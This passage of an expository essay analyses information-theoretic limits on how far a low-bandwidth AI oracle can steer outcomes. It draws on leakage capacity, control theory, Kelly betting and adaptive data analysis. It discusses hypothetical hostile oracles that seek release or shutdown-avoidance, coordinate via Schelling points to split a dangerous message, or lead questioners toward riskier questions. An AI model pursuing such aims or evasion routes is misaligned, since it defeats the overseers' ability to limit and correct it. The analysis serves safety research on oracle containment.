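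Suppose a rescue team is looking for a missing hiker. The map has 1,000 squares, all equally likely, and the team can search only one before dark. Without help, its chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If an oracle that knows where the hiker is can send three bits, it can tell the team which eighth of the map the hiker is in. The team's chance rises to 8 in 1,000.

The general result concerns the min-capacity of a channel, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, a prior being the set of probabilities that the receiver starts with. A simple formula gives it:

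min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x)

The theorem of Alvim and colleagues, which they later named the Miracle Theorem, is that for every prior and every gain function without negative values,

best expected gain after the message ≤ 2^(min-capacity) × best expected gain before it

A channel with 2^k possible messages has a min-capacity of at most k bits. A k-bit answer can therefore multiply a reader's expected gain by at most 2^k, whatever the reader believes and wants. The counting bound contains the same factor, but it concerns the outcomes an AI can bring about by choosing an answer.

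To see why the k-bit case holds, suppose the rescue team has no oracle. It could draw one of the eight possible answers at random and act as though the oracle had sent it. One time in eight, the draw would match the oracle's answer, and the team would do as well as if it had asked. The rest of the time, its gain would be at least zero. So without the oracle, the team can expect at least one eighth of what it would gain with it.

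Min-capacity equals Shannon's capacity when the channel adds no randomness, and otherwise it can be larger. For the line to the dam authority that flips one answer in ten, the formula gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, compared with a Shannon capacity of 0.53. Min-capacity limits the benefit to the reader. If the dam is equally likely to hold or fail, a reader with no advice is right half the time, and one who gets the noisy answer is right 90% of the time, or 1.8 times as often. A limit of 0.53 bits would have allowed a factor of only 1.44, or a success rate of 72%.

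The limit also applies to facts that the answer doesn't mention. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman will learn his height from a statistic that gives that average. The designer of a channel can't foresee every such connection, but the paper proves that the channel's capacity limits the leak whichever connections the receiver knows.

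### A ratio, and only for gains

The theorem limits how many times larger the gain can become, but this may put little limit on the gain itself. If tracks in the snow already give the rescue team a 30% chance of finding the hiker, the bound for a three-bit answer is eight times that, or 240%, which rules nothing out. The bound is most useful for readers who would be unlikely to succeed without the answer.

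Alvim and colleagues illustrate the same point with a program that reveals one of 1,000 users' random ten-bit passwords. An adversary who wants to guess all the passwords at once sees his chance rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. An adversary who needs only one password, no matter whose, sees his rise from 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, but only the second adversary can now expect to succeed. Maximal g-leakage, a more recent measure from *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022), is also a ratio of this kind.

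The restriction to gains matters even more for an oracle, because people often consult one to avoid a loss. Suppose the dam has a 1% chance of breaking each spring. An evacuation costs $1 million, and a flood that catches people in the valley costs $1 billion. Without advice, the authority's best choice is to evacuate every spring, at a cost of $1 million. With a reliable one-bit answer, it evacuates only when the dam is going to break, at an average cost of $10,000. The answer cuts the expected loss by a factor of 100, even though one bit can at most double an expected gain.

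An analyst can turn these losses into gains by measuring how much better each outcome is than the $1 billion disaster. The authority's expected gain then rises from $999 million to $999.99 million, a factor of about 1.001. This is consistent with the theorem, but only because the analyst moved the zero point. The improvement is $990,000 whether the outcomes are measured as losses or gains, which is why Alvim and colleagues also study additive leakage, the expected gain after the message minus the expected gain before it.

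Additive leakage also has problems. Its maximum would be infinite without a limit on the size of the gains, so Alvim and colleagues allow the gain from any one action to vary by at most 1 and then scale the result up to the real stakes. Somebody has to supply those stakes, because the channel doesn't determine them. The largest difference can also be hard to calculate. Even when the receiver only wants to guess a secret in one try, deciding whether some prior makes the difference exceed a given threshold is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all channels. The difference can also mislead, because a rise in the chance of success from 0.000001 to 0.300001 adds exactly as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although the first turns a hopeless attack into a serious one. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if it is large by both measures.

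All these results assume a receiver who knows how the messages relate to the facts. On average, such a receiver can't lose by getting a message, because he can always ignore it. This assumption is cautious when the receiver is a thief, since it means he makes the best possible use of what he learns, but it is risky when the receiver is a person who trusts an oracle. The gain theorem doesn't limit how much that person can lose. If the authority obeys an oracle that outputs "stay" exactly when the dam is about to break and "leave" in all other springs, its expected cost rises from $1 million to almost $11 million.

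## How much of the world a few bits can steer

Suppose an AI's makers pick one of 1,024 towns at random and give the AI the goal of making that town the richest in the country in 50 years. The AI may send a single three-bit answer and has no other effect on the world. Its chance of success is at most 8 in 1,024, or about 0.8%, however much economics it knows.

In any one set of circumstances, the AI's eight possible answers can lead to at most eight different winners among the 1,024 towns. If its goal is one of the other 1,016, it fails. Chance events after the answer don't raise this limit, because for any way those events turn out, there are still at most eight possible winners. The 0.8% limit (8 of 1,024) applies to the average over all goals. If one town was going to finish first whatever the AI answered, an AI with that goal always succeeds.

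The general result follows from the data-processing inequality. Let G be the AI's goal, M its answer, S the circumstances in which it answers, and W the state of the world at any later time. If the makers chose G independently of S, and G can affect the world only through M, then

I(G;W) ≤ I(G;M|S) ≤ log₂(number of possible answers) = k

The middle term is the information the answer carries about the goal for someone who already knows the circumstances. The limit holds for any reader and any length of time, even if the AI knows far more about S than its readers do.

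Noise between the answer and the outcome lowers the figure further. When the dam authority did the opposite of the oracle's one-bit answer one time in ten, the state of the valley carried only 0.53 bits about the oracle's choice. If a newspaper then gets the story wrong one time in ten, its headline carries 0.32 bits. The number of people affected can grow along the way, from the valley's 40,000 residents to a newspaper readership that may be in the millions, but the AI's control over what happens to them becomes less precise.

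### Two futures can differ in almost everything

The 2^k futures open to the AI can differ from each other by any amount, as "launch" and "hold" did for the missile crew. Suppose a city has 10,000 street lamps and a master switch that turns them all on or all off. The lamps have 2^10,000 possible on-off patterns, but a person at the switch can produce only two of them. The person settles only one bit, even though flipping the switch changes all 10,000 lamps, because the electricians who wired the lamps together settled the rest.

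An oracle's one-bit answer could work in the same way. Suppose a laboratory has built a second, more capable AI and will start it if the oracle answers "run". The second AI might then reorganise the whole economy. The oracle would have chosen whether that happened, but it could have chosen the second AI's aims only if the laboratory had prepared several versions and the oracle had enough bits to pick one.

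How much protection a three-bit limit gives depends on how specific the oracle's aims are. Making one particular town the richest of 1,024 is a specific aim, and three bits are far too few to achieve it reliably. An aim such as "nobody can switch me off" might be compatible with many futures, including many disasters. Three bits are enough for that aim if one of the eight available answers leads to any of those futures.

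### What a controller gains by looking

A short answer can also help its reader to control something. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller's information is worth when the task is to make a system more predictable. They measured success by the fall in the system's entropy,

ΔH = H(X) − H(X′)

where X is the system's state before the controller acts and X′ is its state afterwards.

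Their simplest example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or reverse, an operation called NOT. For instance, a sluice gate might be equally likely to be open or shut, with one button that reverses it. An operator who can't see the gate gains nothing by pressing the button, because the gate is still equally likely to be open or shut. An operator who can see it presses the button only when the gate is open, so it always ends up shut. The gate's entropy falls from one bit to zero, and the operator needed one bit of information to do this.

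If the operator has to rely on a gauge that is wrong one time in ten, the gauge supplies 0.53 bits of information. The gate ends up open 10% of the time, so its remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. Its entropy has again fallen by the amount of information supplied.

Information can also fail to improve the outcome. If the gate starts shut 90% of the time, the same gauge supplies 0.21 bits, but an operator who always follows it still leaves the gate open 10% of the time, as often as if nobody had touched the button.

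Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers all these cases:

ΔH with observation ≤ largest ΔH without observation + I(X;C)

Here C is the action the controller chooses, and I(X;C) is the information about the system that goes into that choice. Each bit of this information can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. The blind term is zero for the button that reverses the gate. For a button that shut the gate whether it was open or already shut, the blind term would be one bit, and the operator would not need to look at the gate first.

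The proof in Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller that looks first as a collection of blind ones. Once the controller has observed something and settled on action c, it is in the same position as a blind controller whose system starts from the narrower distribution P(x|c). The entropy can then fall by no more than the blind maximum. Averaging over all the actions gives

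H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − largest blind ΔH

and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem. The blind maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, because an observation can leave the controller facing a distribution quite unlike the original one.

For an oracle, the theorem limits how much a k-bit answer can help an operator who has no other information. Suppose there are 20 independent gates, each with a button that opens it if shut and shuts it if open, and the oracle can see them all but sends only eight bits. At least 12 bits of uncertainty about the gates will remain. The operator could use the answer to make sure eight gates are shut, but would have to leave the other 12 to chance, so all 20 would be shut only one time in 4,096.

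The theorem concerns how predictable an outcome is, not how desirable it is. A gate that is always open during a flood also has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, but they treat the ability to limit it as a precondition.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, stated a similar limit in 1956. His law of requisite variety says that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different ones. If a doctor has four drugs for eight illnesses, and no drug has the same result on any two illnesses, treating all eight must produce at least two different results. In bits, the illnesses have a variety of 3 and the drugs 2, so the results have a variety of at least 1.

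Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, express the law in terms of entropy. A controller can reduce the uncertainty of what it controls by at most the entropy of its own actions. They say that Touchette and Lloyd had recently rediscovered this result, but the two results differ slightly. Touchette and Lloyd count only the information about the system that goes into the action, so the variety in an operator's random button presses doesn't count. They also add the blind term for actions that work against many disturbances at once.

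*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states that the entropy of the controlled output is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the capacity of the regulator's channel. This omits the blind term, which is the entropy a regulator can remove without observing anything. Suppose a city has 10,000 lamps, each with its own switch, and a master switch that turns them all off. If each lamp is independently on or off with equal probability, the entropy is 10,000 bits, and someone who uses the master switch reduces it to zero without looking at any of the lamps. The inequality holds only where no such action is available.

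*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies Ashby's law to people's control over AI and distinguishes a system's "intrinsic variety", what it can do, from its "effective variety", what it will do. The law concerns effective variety. A dam authority might have ten evacuation plans, but if it acts only on an oracle's yes or no, it will use at most two. Speed also matters, since a heater that responds too slowly can't keep a room warm even if it is powerful enough.

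### Control over many steps

Touchette and Lloyd proved their theorem for a single action, and it becomes much weaker when a controller acts repeatedly. Applying it to each step and adding up the results counts the blind term once per step. If a button shuts the gate, the total limit over ten steps is at least ten bits, even though the gate holds only one bit.

In *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, Bania (2019) calls the many-step version of the limit in Touchette's master's thesis "very weak". That version compares the controller with the best blind strategy and adds up the information used at each step, but it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. Other strategies may break it because the sum leaves out links between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd left controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future work,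 and these include a reader who remembers an oracle's earlier answers.

Bania also proves limits on the expected penalty for errors, which is closer to what people care about than entropy. In his simplest example, a quantity starts at an unknown distance from its target, drawn from a bell curve, and the controller makes one correction. The penalty is the square of the remaining error. One bit can divide the expected penalty by at most four, which halves the typical error. If a ship is typically 8 km off course, one bit can reduce that to 4 km at best, and three bits to 1 km.

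Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a limit for controllers that hold a system steady indefinitely, and they allow the controller to use its whole history. The controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random. If a faulty sluice gate reverses itself at an average rate of γ times a day, and the operator wants it shut for a share p of the time, the minimum in bits per day is

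(2p − 1) γ log₂(p / (1 − p))

If a gate reverses itself once a day on average, keeping it shut 70% of the time requires 0.5 bits a day, 90% requires 2.5 bits, and 99% requires 6.5 bits. The requirement grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. An operator who receives only one bit a day can keep the gate shut at most about 78% of the time.

The controller that needs the least information sometimes takes the wrong action by design. To keep the gate shut 90% of the time, it reopens a shut gate about once every nine days. These errors make its actions depend less closely on the gate's state, so choosing them takes less information.

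Leighton and colleagues point out that their limit is useful only when the aim is to hold a system within a narrow range. If the aim is to spread it over a wider range than it would occupy on its own, control may need no information. A saboteur who wants the gates of a well-run dam to open and shut unpredictably can decide each movement by tossing a coin. A narrow channel is therefore a much tighter restriction on an AI that needs to keep the world in a particular state than on one that only wants to disrupt it.

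### A million bits behind a 50-bit password

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, similarly conjectured that an agent that observes n bits about its surroundings can steer by at most n bits more than it could without observing anything. He measured steering by how much the outcome reveals about the agent's goal, taking the largest value over all strategies.

The gate with the reversing button fits the conjecture. An operator who can't see whether the gate is open has no control over where it ends up, so they have zero bits of steering. Seeing the gate gives them one bit of observation and lets them leave it open or shut as they choose, which is one bit of steering.

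Wentworth then gave a counterexample to his own conjecture. A channel can carry a message of a million bits, but a random 50-bit password protects it. The sender submits a guess at the password together with the message. If the guess is right, the message comes out at the other end, and if it is wrong, only a zero comes out. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the channel carries about

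2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

or roughly a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password can send all million bits. According to the conjecture, the 50 observed bits should have added at most 50 bits of steering, but they added almost a million.

In this example, 50 bits multiply steering by about 2⁵⁰, an average of about one doubling per bit. The sluice gate example also shows that an observed bit can do more than double steering, because one bit raised it there from zero, and doubling zero gives zero.

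The example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because the theorem's blind term already includes the million bits. Suppose the channel leads to a memory of a million random bits, which the message replaces only if its password guess is right. The blind term is a maximum over all starting distributions, including one in which the password is always the same. In that case, a blind controller that always enters that password and a million zeros lowers the entropy by a million bits. The theorem therefore limits the reduction by a controller that has seen a random 50-bit password to 1,000,050 bits, and the actual reduction is 1,000,000. A blind controller facing a random password would lower the entropy by only about a billionth of a bit, but the theorem uses the million-bit maximum.

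The limit on an oracle's steering also holds in Wentworth's example, because the sender submits 1,000,050 bits. An oracle that had to send the 50-bit password through a 60-bit channel would have only ten bits left for its message. But the limit applies only to the oracle's own steering. If the oracle tells a reader the password, which takes about 11 random letters, the reader can send a million bits of their own choosing. The oracle has then chosen who gets the power, but not the details of how that person uses it.

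### What else the sender needs to know

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the pseudonymous writer dr s (2023) found the password example unsatisfying and asked what assumptions it relies on. The post models the world as a long string of bits that changes according to fixed rules, which never destroy information, in keeping with the laws of physics. Some rules can act as a lock, for example by comparing two groups of bits and moving a third group only if the first two match.

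In this model, too, there is no limit on how much steering one observed bit can add, but the string must already contain the mechanism that makes this possible, and the agent must know the rule that operates it. In a world of about a billion bits, specifying one position takes 30 bits. If each moved bit needs an instruction that names four positions, a rule that moves a million bits takes 120 million bits to write out in full, so by this count the agent needs many more bits of knowledge than it gains in steering.

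This accounting overstates the bits needed to describe regular rules, which have short descriptions. The same rule, written as a loop that repeats one instruction a million times, takes only about 140 bits. As dr s acknowledges, the laws of nature are regular in this way, which is why knowing a few of them is so useful. The information needed to know the rules is therefore a practical obstacle rather than a firm limit.

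An agent that doesn't know some of the rules also loses control over time. If one operation in ten is unknown to the agent and can alter any of a million bits, half of the bits the agent relies on will have changed after about seven million operations. Even with the right password, the agent may then fail to open a lock because the lock has changed without its knowledge.

### How lock-like an oracle's readers are

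People build many locks on purpose. A bank moves money for anyone who enters the right password, and computers install any update with the right digital signature. Some scientific facts work similarly. A chemist who already has the reactor and the raw materials may need only the name of a catalyst. As with the missile crew, other people have already done most of the work.

Random testing rarely finds such locks. Trying every 50-bit password at a million a second would take almost 36 years. Even an empowerment calculation would put the sender's influence at a billionth of a bit if it covered only actions chosen without seeing the password. The counting bound does allow for the danger, since it reaches 1 if any single message is certain to open the vault. A short list of permitted answers helps, because an AI that knows the password can't send it in a single answer unless the password is on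 the list.

A password system rejects a guess with one wrong letter, but human readers usually respond the same way to many different messages. A dam authority that asked whether its dam was safe would evacuate the valley on reading "no", "leave now" or "it will break tonight". This variety means that people who test the authority's reactions should discover the danger quickly. But a reader may also react to a rare message that only a well-informed AI would know to send, such as the name of a missing relative, and tests with ordinary messages would probably miss it.

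Institutions can also reduce what a short message can unlock, as a laboratory does when it tests each compound an oracle names. If a bank limits transfers made with one password to $1,000 a day, a thief who learns the 50-bit password can take only $1,000, rather than the whole account, before the bank has a chance to notice.

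## What happens when the questions are repeated

If each of n answers carries at most k bits, together they carry at most nk bits and can form up to 2^(nk) different sequences. Ten five-bit answers, for example, can carry a 50-bit password. A limit on each answer therefore gives little protection if people consult the oracle every week.

The counting bound applies to repeated questions if we treat the whole sequence of answers as one long message. The bound's factor is 32 for a single five-bit answer and 2^50, or about 10¹⁵, for ten of them. The bound therefore guarantees a risk of catastrophe below one in a million only if a random sequence of ten answers would cause a catastrophe with probability below about 10⁻²¹.

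The full factor matters only when harm can depend on the combination of answers. Suppose people fix all ten questions in advance, the harm from each answer doesn't depend on the others, and a random answer to any one question has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The oracle can then raise each risk at most 32-fold, and the ten risks add up to at most 10 × 32 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in three million. The combination does matter if the answers are ten pieces of a vault's password, because the vault opens only when all ten are correct.

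### A gambler with a private wire

Effects can also multiply when a reader uses the gains from one answer to act on the next. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are equally matched, and the bets pay even money. Because the gambler knows who won, he bets all his money each time and doubles it. After 20 error-free one-bit tips, one dollar has become 2^20 dollars, or $1,048,576.

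If the tips are sometimes wrong, staking everything is ruinous. With tips that are right 55% of the time, the average fortune after 20 bets is 6.7 times the original stake, but only one gambler in 156,000 has any money left. Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. If he starts with V₀, then after W wins and L losses he has

V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

If a tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, his capital grows fastest in the long run when f = q − p. The growth rate, in doublings per bet, is then

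G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

This is the mutual information between the tip and the result, calculated with the same formula that gave 0.53 bits for the noisy line to the dam authority. For tips that are right 55% of the time, the gambler should bet 10% of his capital each time, and G is only 0.0072. Over 1,000 tips, that still comes to 7.2 doublings, which multiplies his money by about 150 if he wins exactly 550 bets. His actual gain depends heavily on luck. With 534 wins, about one standard deviation fewer, he has six times his starting capital, and with 566 he has about 3,700 times.

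Kelly proved the same result for events with any number of outcomes. If the odds are fair, meaning that the payouts match the true probabilities, the best growth rate equals the mutual information. If the odds are unfair but the track takes no cut, the tips still raise the gambler's best growth rate by exactly that amount. Tune (2013) points out in a set of lecture slides, *Information Theory*, that the increase can't exceed the capacity of the wire.

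Alvim and colleagues' theorem about expected gains allows much faster growth than Kelly's formula. With a tip that is right 55% of the time, the expected fortune can grow by a factor of up to 1.1 per bet. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet reaches that limit on average, but he almost certainly goes broke. Kelly's formula describes the growth a gambler is likely to see over a long series of bets.

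It also assumes that the gambler knows how reliable the tips are. Tips that are right only 45% of the time carry as much information as tips that are right 55% of the time, because he could bet against them. But if he believes they are right 55% of the time and follows each one with 10% of his capital, 1,000 bets will typically turn $1 million into about 29 cents.

### What stops the fortune from growing

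In real markets, large bets change the odds. At many racetracks the winners share all the money staked, so betting on a horse lowers its payout. Suppose other people have staked $500 on each of two horses. A gambler who knows the winner and bets $500 on it makes a profit of $250, and no bet can win more than the $500 staked on the loser. Kelly thought the same effect probably occurs in stock market speculation. Once the gambler's bets are large compared with the market, he can no longer double his money each time.

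Fees can have a large effect too. If a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.90 instead of $2, the 1,000 tips multiply the gambler's money by about three instead of 150. If it returns less than about $1.82, the tips are worthless, because he would lose money on average by following them.

The growth also depends on reinvestment. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. Twenty perfect tips would earn this gambler $20. An institution could likewise stake a fixed sum on each of an oracle's answers, however well the earlier ones had turned out.

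### Two oracles with five bits each

Splitting a question between several oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider people who are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If L is the list of 32 permitted half-answers, the full answer comes from L × L, the set of 1,024 ordered pairs, which may not be safe even if L is. For example, L might be a list of 32 cleaning products, each safe to use by itself. If one oracle names bleach and the other names ammonia, mixing them will produce a toxic gas.

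The oracles may also have a reason to choose a dangerous pair. If people can't judge the first half of the answer until they have the second, neither oracle will have received its reward when people read the complete message. If that message leads people to release the oracles, both can get the maximum reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each reward before asking the next question. People run the first oracle, check its half of the answer, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from a message that the second one completes.

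This works only if people can check half an answer by itself. Engineers looking for a leak among 1,024 valves could ask one oracle which of 32 sections contains it, pressure-test that section, and settle the reward before asking another oracle which of the section's 32 valves is leaking. The method doesn't suit a question about which of 1,024 shares will do best next week, because the second half of the answer would be useless by the time anyone could check the first. Settling the rewards also removes only the motive for giving a dangerous pair of answers, so two oracles could still name bleach and ammonia by accident.

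### Coordination without communication

The oracles might be able to cooperate even if they can't exchange messages. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) proposed a scheme that depends on the AIs not cooperating. He imagined getting a long mathematical proof from a series of hostile AIs, which he called genies, that each care most about being released rather than destroyed. Each genie submits its proof to an automatic checker, and people see only whether the proof passed, as with Yudkowsky's prover. The genie is released if its proof passes and destroyed if it fails.

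People ask one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. They then ask further genies whether there is a proof of that length that starts with 0, or with 10, until they have found every digit. If every genie submits a proof whenever it can, people get the shortest proof the genies could find and, among proofs of that length, the first in numerical order, so no genie has chosen its content. This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano wrote that a cleverer method could extract a proof of length one trillion with about 80 questions. In that method, random conditions rule out all the alternatives, and then the last genie sends the whole proof.

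A commenter objected that the genies could work out that they were in similar situations and settle on the same plan without communicating. They would look for a Schelling point, an option that each expects the others to choose because it stands out. The plan might be to submit only proofs that contain a certain hidden message to the readers. If the shortest proof has 10,000 digits and the shortest one with the message has 12,000, 2,000 genies would have to withhold a proof and accept destruction.

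Christiano replied that no genie would make this sacrifice, because each cares most about its own fate. Another commenter answered that an AI that had taken over the world might be able to undo the punishment. Christiano later added a note to his post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online post about the low-bandwidth design, suggested another way this could happen. An oracle may treat its own answer as evidence of how other oracles have answered, if they reason as it does. Suppose two identical oracles can each earn a reward of 0.9 for an honest half-answer. Either can instead send half of a message that leads to their release, which earns 1 if the other oracle sends the other half and 0 if it doesn't. If an oracle treats its choice as evidence about its twin, sending its half looks better, because the twin almost certainly does the same.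 If it instead evaluates each answer as though somebody had forced it to give that answer, in the sense of Pearl's do(), its choice has no effect on the twin. Honesty then looks better unless the oracle already thinks the twin is more than 90% likely to send its half.

Settling each reward early also helps here, since an oracle gains nothing from a release after its reward is final. But the commenter noted that earlier oracles might have arranged for a release to happen just before the current oracle shuts down.

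The counting bound holds even if the oracles coordinate perfectly, because it treats all their answers as one message. But the count has to cover every oracle whose answers could combine, including those run by other organisations.

### A test set that people use too often

Statisticians have largely solved a similar problem. Developers measure a program's accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples they keep out of its training. If they adjust the program after each measurement, it can gradually come to fit the accidental features of those examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contained no pattern. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen at random from two, so no program could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst had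 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. It picked 500 of the numbers that were slightly correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a program that scored over 63% on the test set.

Dwork and colleagues give a guarantee that uses the same arithmetic as the counting bound. Suppose that for any program fixed in advance, the test score is misleading with probability at most β. If the developers choose a program after seeing earlier results from the test set, and those results could have come out in N different ways, they could have chosen at most N different programs. The probability of a misleading score is therefore at most N × β. If the earlier results contain b bits, N is 2^b.

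In this setting, β is the probability that a fixed program's score is wrong by five percentage points or more. With 10,000 test examples, it is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²². The bound rises to about one in 2.3 million after 50 yes/no results and exceeds 100% after 72. Exact scores raise it much faster, because a score out of 10,000 has 10,001 possible values and so carries up to 13.3 bits. The bound reaches 4% after five exact scores and exceeds 100% after six.

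A series of results carries much less information when nearly all of them are the same. In one of Dwork and colleagues' methods, developers learn only whether each check has failed, and they must stop using the test set after a fixed number of failures. A series of 1,000 checks with at most three failures can come out in about 167 million ways, so it carries at most 27.3 bits instead of 1,000. A dam authority could limit the information from its oracle in the same way by asking one question a day and stopping for good after the third "no". According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used a similar count to keep the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate.

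### Average errors and rare disasters

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, instead used mutual information to limit the average error. They considered a researcher who calculates many estimates and decides which one to report after looking at the data. The bias is the average difference between the reported estimate and its true value, and they proved that

|bias| ≤ σ √(2I)

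Here σ measures the random error in each estimate, and I is the mutual information between the researcher's choice and the estimates. If a biologist tests 2,000 genes that have no real effect and reports the one with the strongest result, her choice carries up to 11 bits. The formula uses natural logarithms, so each bit counts as 0.69 and I is at most 7.6. The average exaggeration is then at most 3.9σ. If she had chosen the gene in advance, both I and the bias would be zero. Quadrupling the information only doubles the maximum bias.

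But as Dwork and colleagues note, a limit on mutual information doesn't ensure that rare disasters stay rare. Mutual information is an average, so it can hide them, as it did with Smith's program that printed a whole secret one time in eight. To protect against them, designers need to count the messages the oracle could send, as the counting bound does.

### Why adaptive questions are harder

Suppose developers write 51 programs before they see any results from the test set. The probability that any of the 51 scores is wrong by five points is at most 51β, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose they learn only whether each program passed, and use the results so far to write the next one. The 51st program could then be any of 2^50 programs, and the bound for that program alone is about 22 trillion times the earlier bound for all 51. The developers still write only 51 programs, but chance features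 of the test set now help determine which ones.

If people base each question to an oracle on its previous answer, the oracle helps choose what they ask. Twenty yes/no answers can lead them to any of about a million final questions. A hostile oracle could guide them towards a question whose permitted answers are more dangerous than any they would have approved at the start.

Adding noise to the answers can reduce the error that adaptive questions cause. Russo and Zou calculated how the typical error of a test result grows when an analyst asks k adaptive questions. It can grow in proportion to √k when the answers are exact, but at most in proportion to the fourth root of k with the right amount of noise. Ignoring constants, those factors are 100 and 10 for 10,000 questions. The typical error doesn't grow at all if the list of questions is fixed in advance.

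Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, distinguishes between a system that stores its first answer to a question and one that produces a fresh answer each time. Repeating a question to the first kind reveals nothing new, so it uses no extra bits. Fresh answers can provide more evidence, and Wang shows that if they are independent, the chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of answers. If five independent yes/no answers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

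Those five answers can form 32 patterns, however, which lets a hostile oracle send five bits. A filter that shows only the majority verdict reduces this to one bit. The majority may still be no more reliable than a single answer, because a hostile oracle can give the same wrong answer every time.

### A lifetime budget of bits

Russo and Zou suggest giving a data analyst an "information budget". The analyst decides in advance how much information to take from the data, subtracts the amount each answer reveals, and stops when the budget runs out. An oracle's designers could do the same by counting its possible messages. The counting bound and the limit on steering would then cover the oracle's whole lifetime, regardless of the order of the questions or how far ahead the oracle plans.

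A lifetime budget for the oracle's output would have to be very small. If a random sequence of answers had a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of causing a catastrophe, and people were willing to accept a risk of one in a million, the oracle could send about 30 bits in its lifetime, or six five-bit answers. One page of ordinary English, at about 7,000 bits, is more than 200 times that budget. All copies of the AI would have to share the budget, because otherwise people could get around it by starting a new copy.

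Even a small budget doesn't limit how much a single answer matters, since the first bit could still launch a missile.

Designers also can't safely renew the budget every year, because readers remember earlier answers. Someone who already has 49 bits of a 50-bit password needs only one more. Statisticians who have exhausted a test set can collect new examples, whose accidental features the old results don't reveal, but people who have exhausted an oracle's budget can't replace the world that its answers have already affected. Statisticians can calculate β from the size of the test set, whereas nobody knows how to calculate the risk from a random sequence of an oracle's answers.

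## Counting the effects of an agent's actions in bits

Before an AI acts, we can put an upper limit on its influence by counting the messages it could send. To find out how close an agent comes to that limit, we have to count the outcomes its actions can bring about in the world.

Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what happens later, is the best-known measure of this kind. According to the survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They suggested that, because evolution rarely gives an animal feedback on a single decision, animals might follow the simpler rule of staying where they can still do many different things. Empowerment is max I(A;S), where A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors report afterwards. If chance plays no part, this is the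 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach.

### A room with a locked door

Suppose a robot stands on the centre tile of a three-by-three-tile room. At each step it can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports only which tile it is on. A door in the middle of the east wall leads to a second room of the same size. If the door is locked, the robot can be on any of 9 tiles after five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If the door is open, it can be on any of 18 tiles, so its empowerment is 4.17 bits, exactly one bit more, whether or not it ever goes through the door.

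The result depends on how many steps the agent can take. With a single step, the robot can reach five tiles whether or not the door is locked, which gives 2.32 bits. In the 10-by-10 maze that Klyubin and his colleagues studied, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 tiles, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps, an agent could get from any tile to any other. Every position, whether a dead end or a crossroads, would then score 6.64 bits.

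Empowerment also depends on what the sensors record. In another of the 2005 experiments, the agent could push a box. When it couldn't sense the box, every position had the same empowerment. When it could, positions near the box had higher empowerment, because two routes to the same tile could leave the box in different places and the agent could tell those results apart. Its ability to move the box was the same in both cases. If the robot's sensor also recorded every move the robot made, all 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences would count as different results, and its empowerment would be 11.6 bits whether the door was open or locked.

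### Two authorities with the same records

Because empowerment concerns what actions cause, it uses the probabilities for forced actions, in Pearl's do() notation. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, defined a measure of the influence that a variable X actually has on a variable Y:

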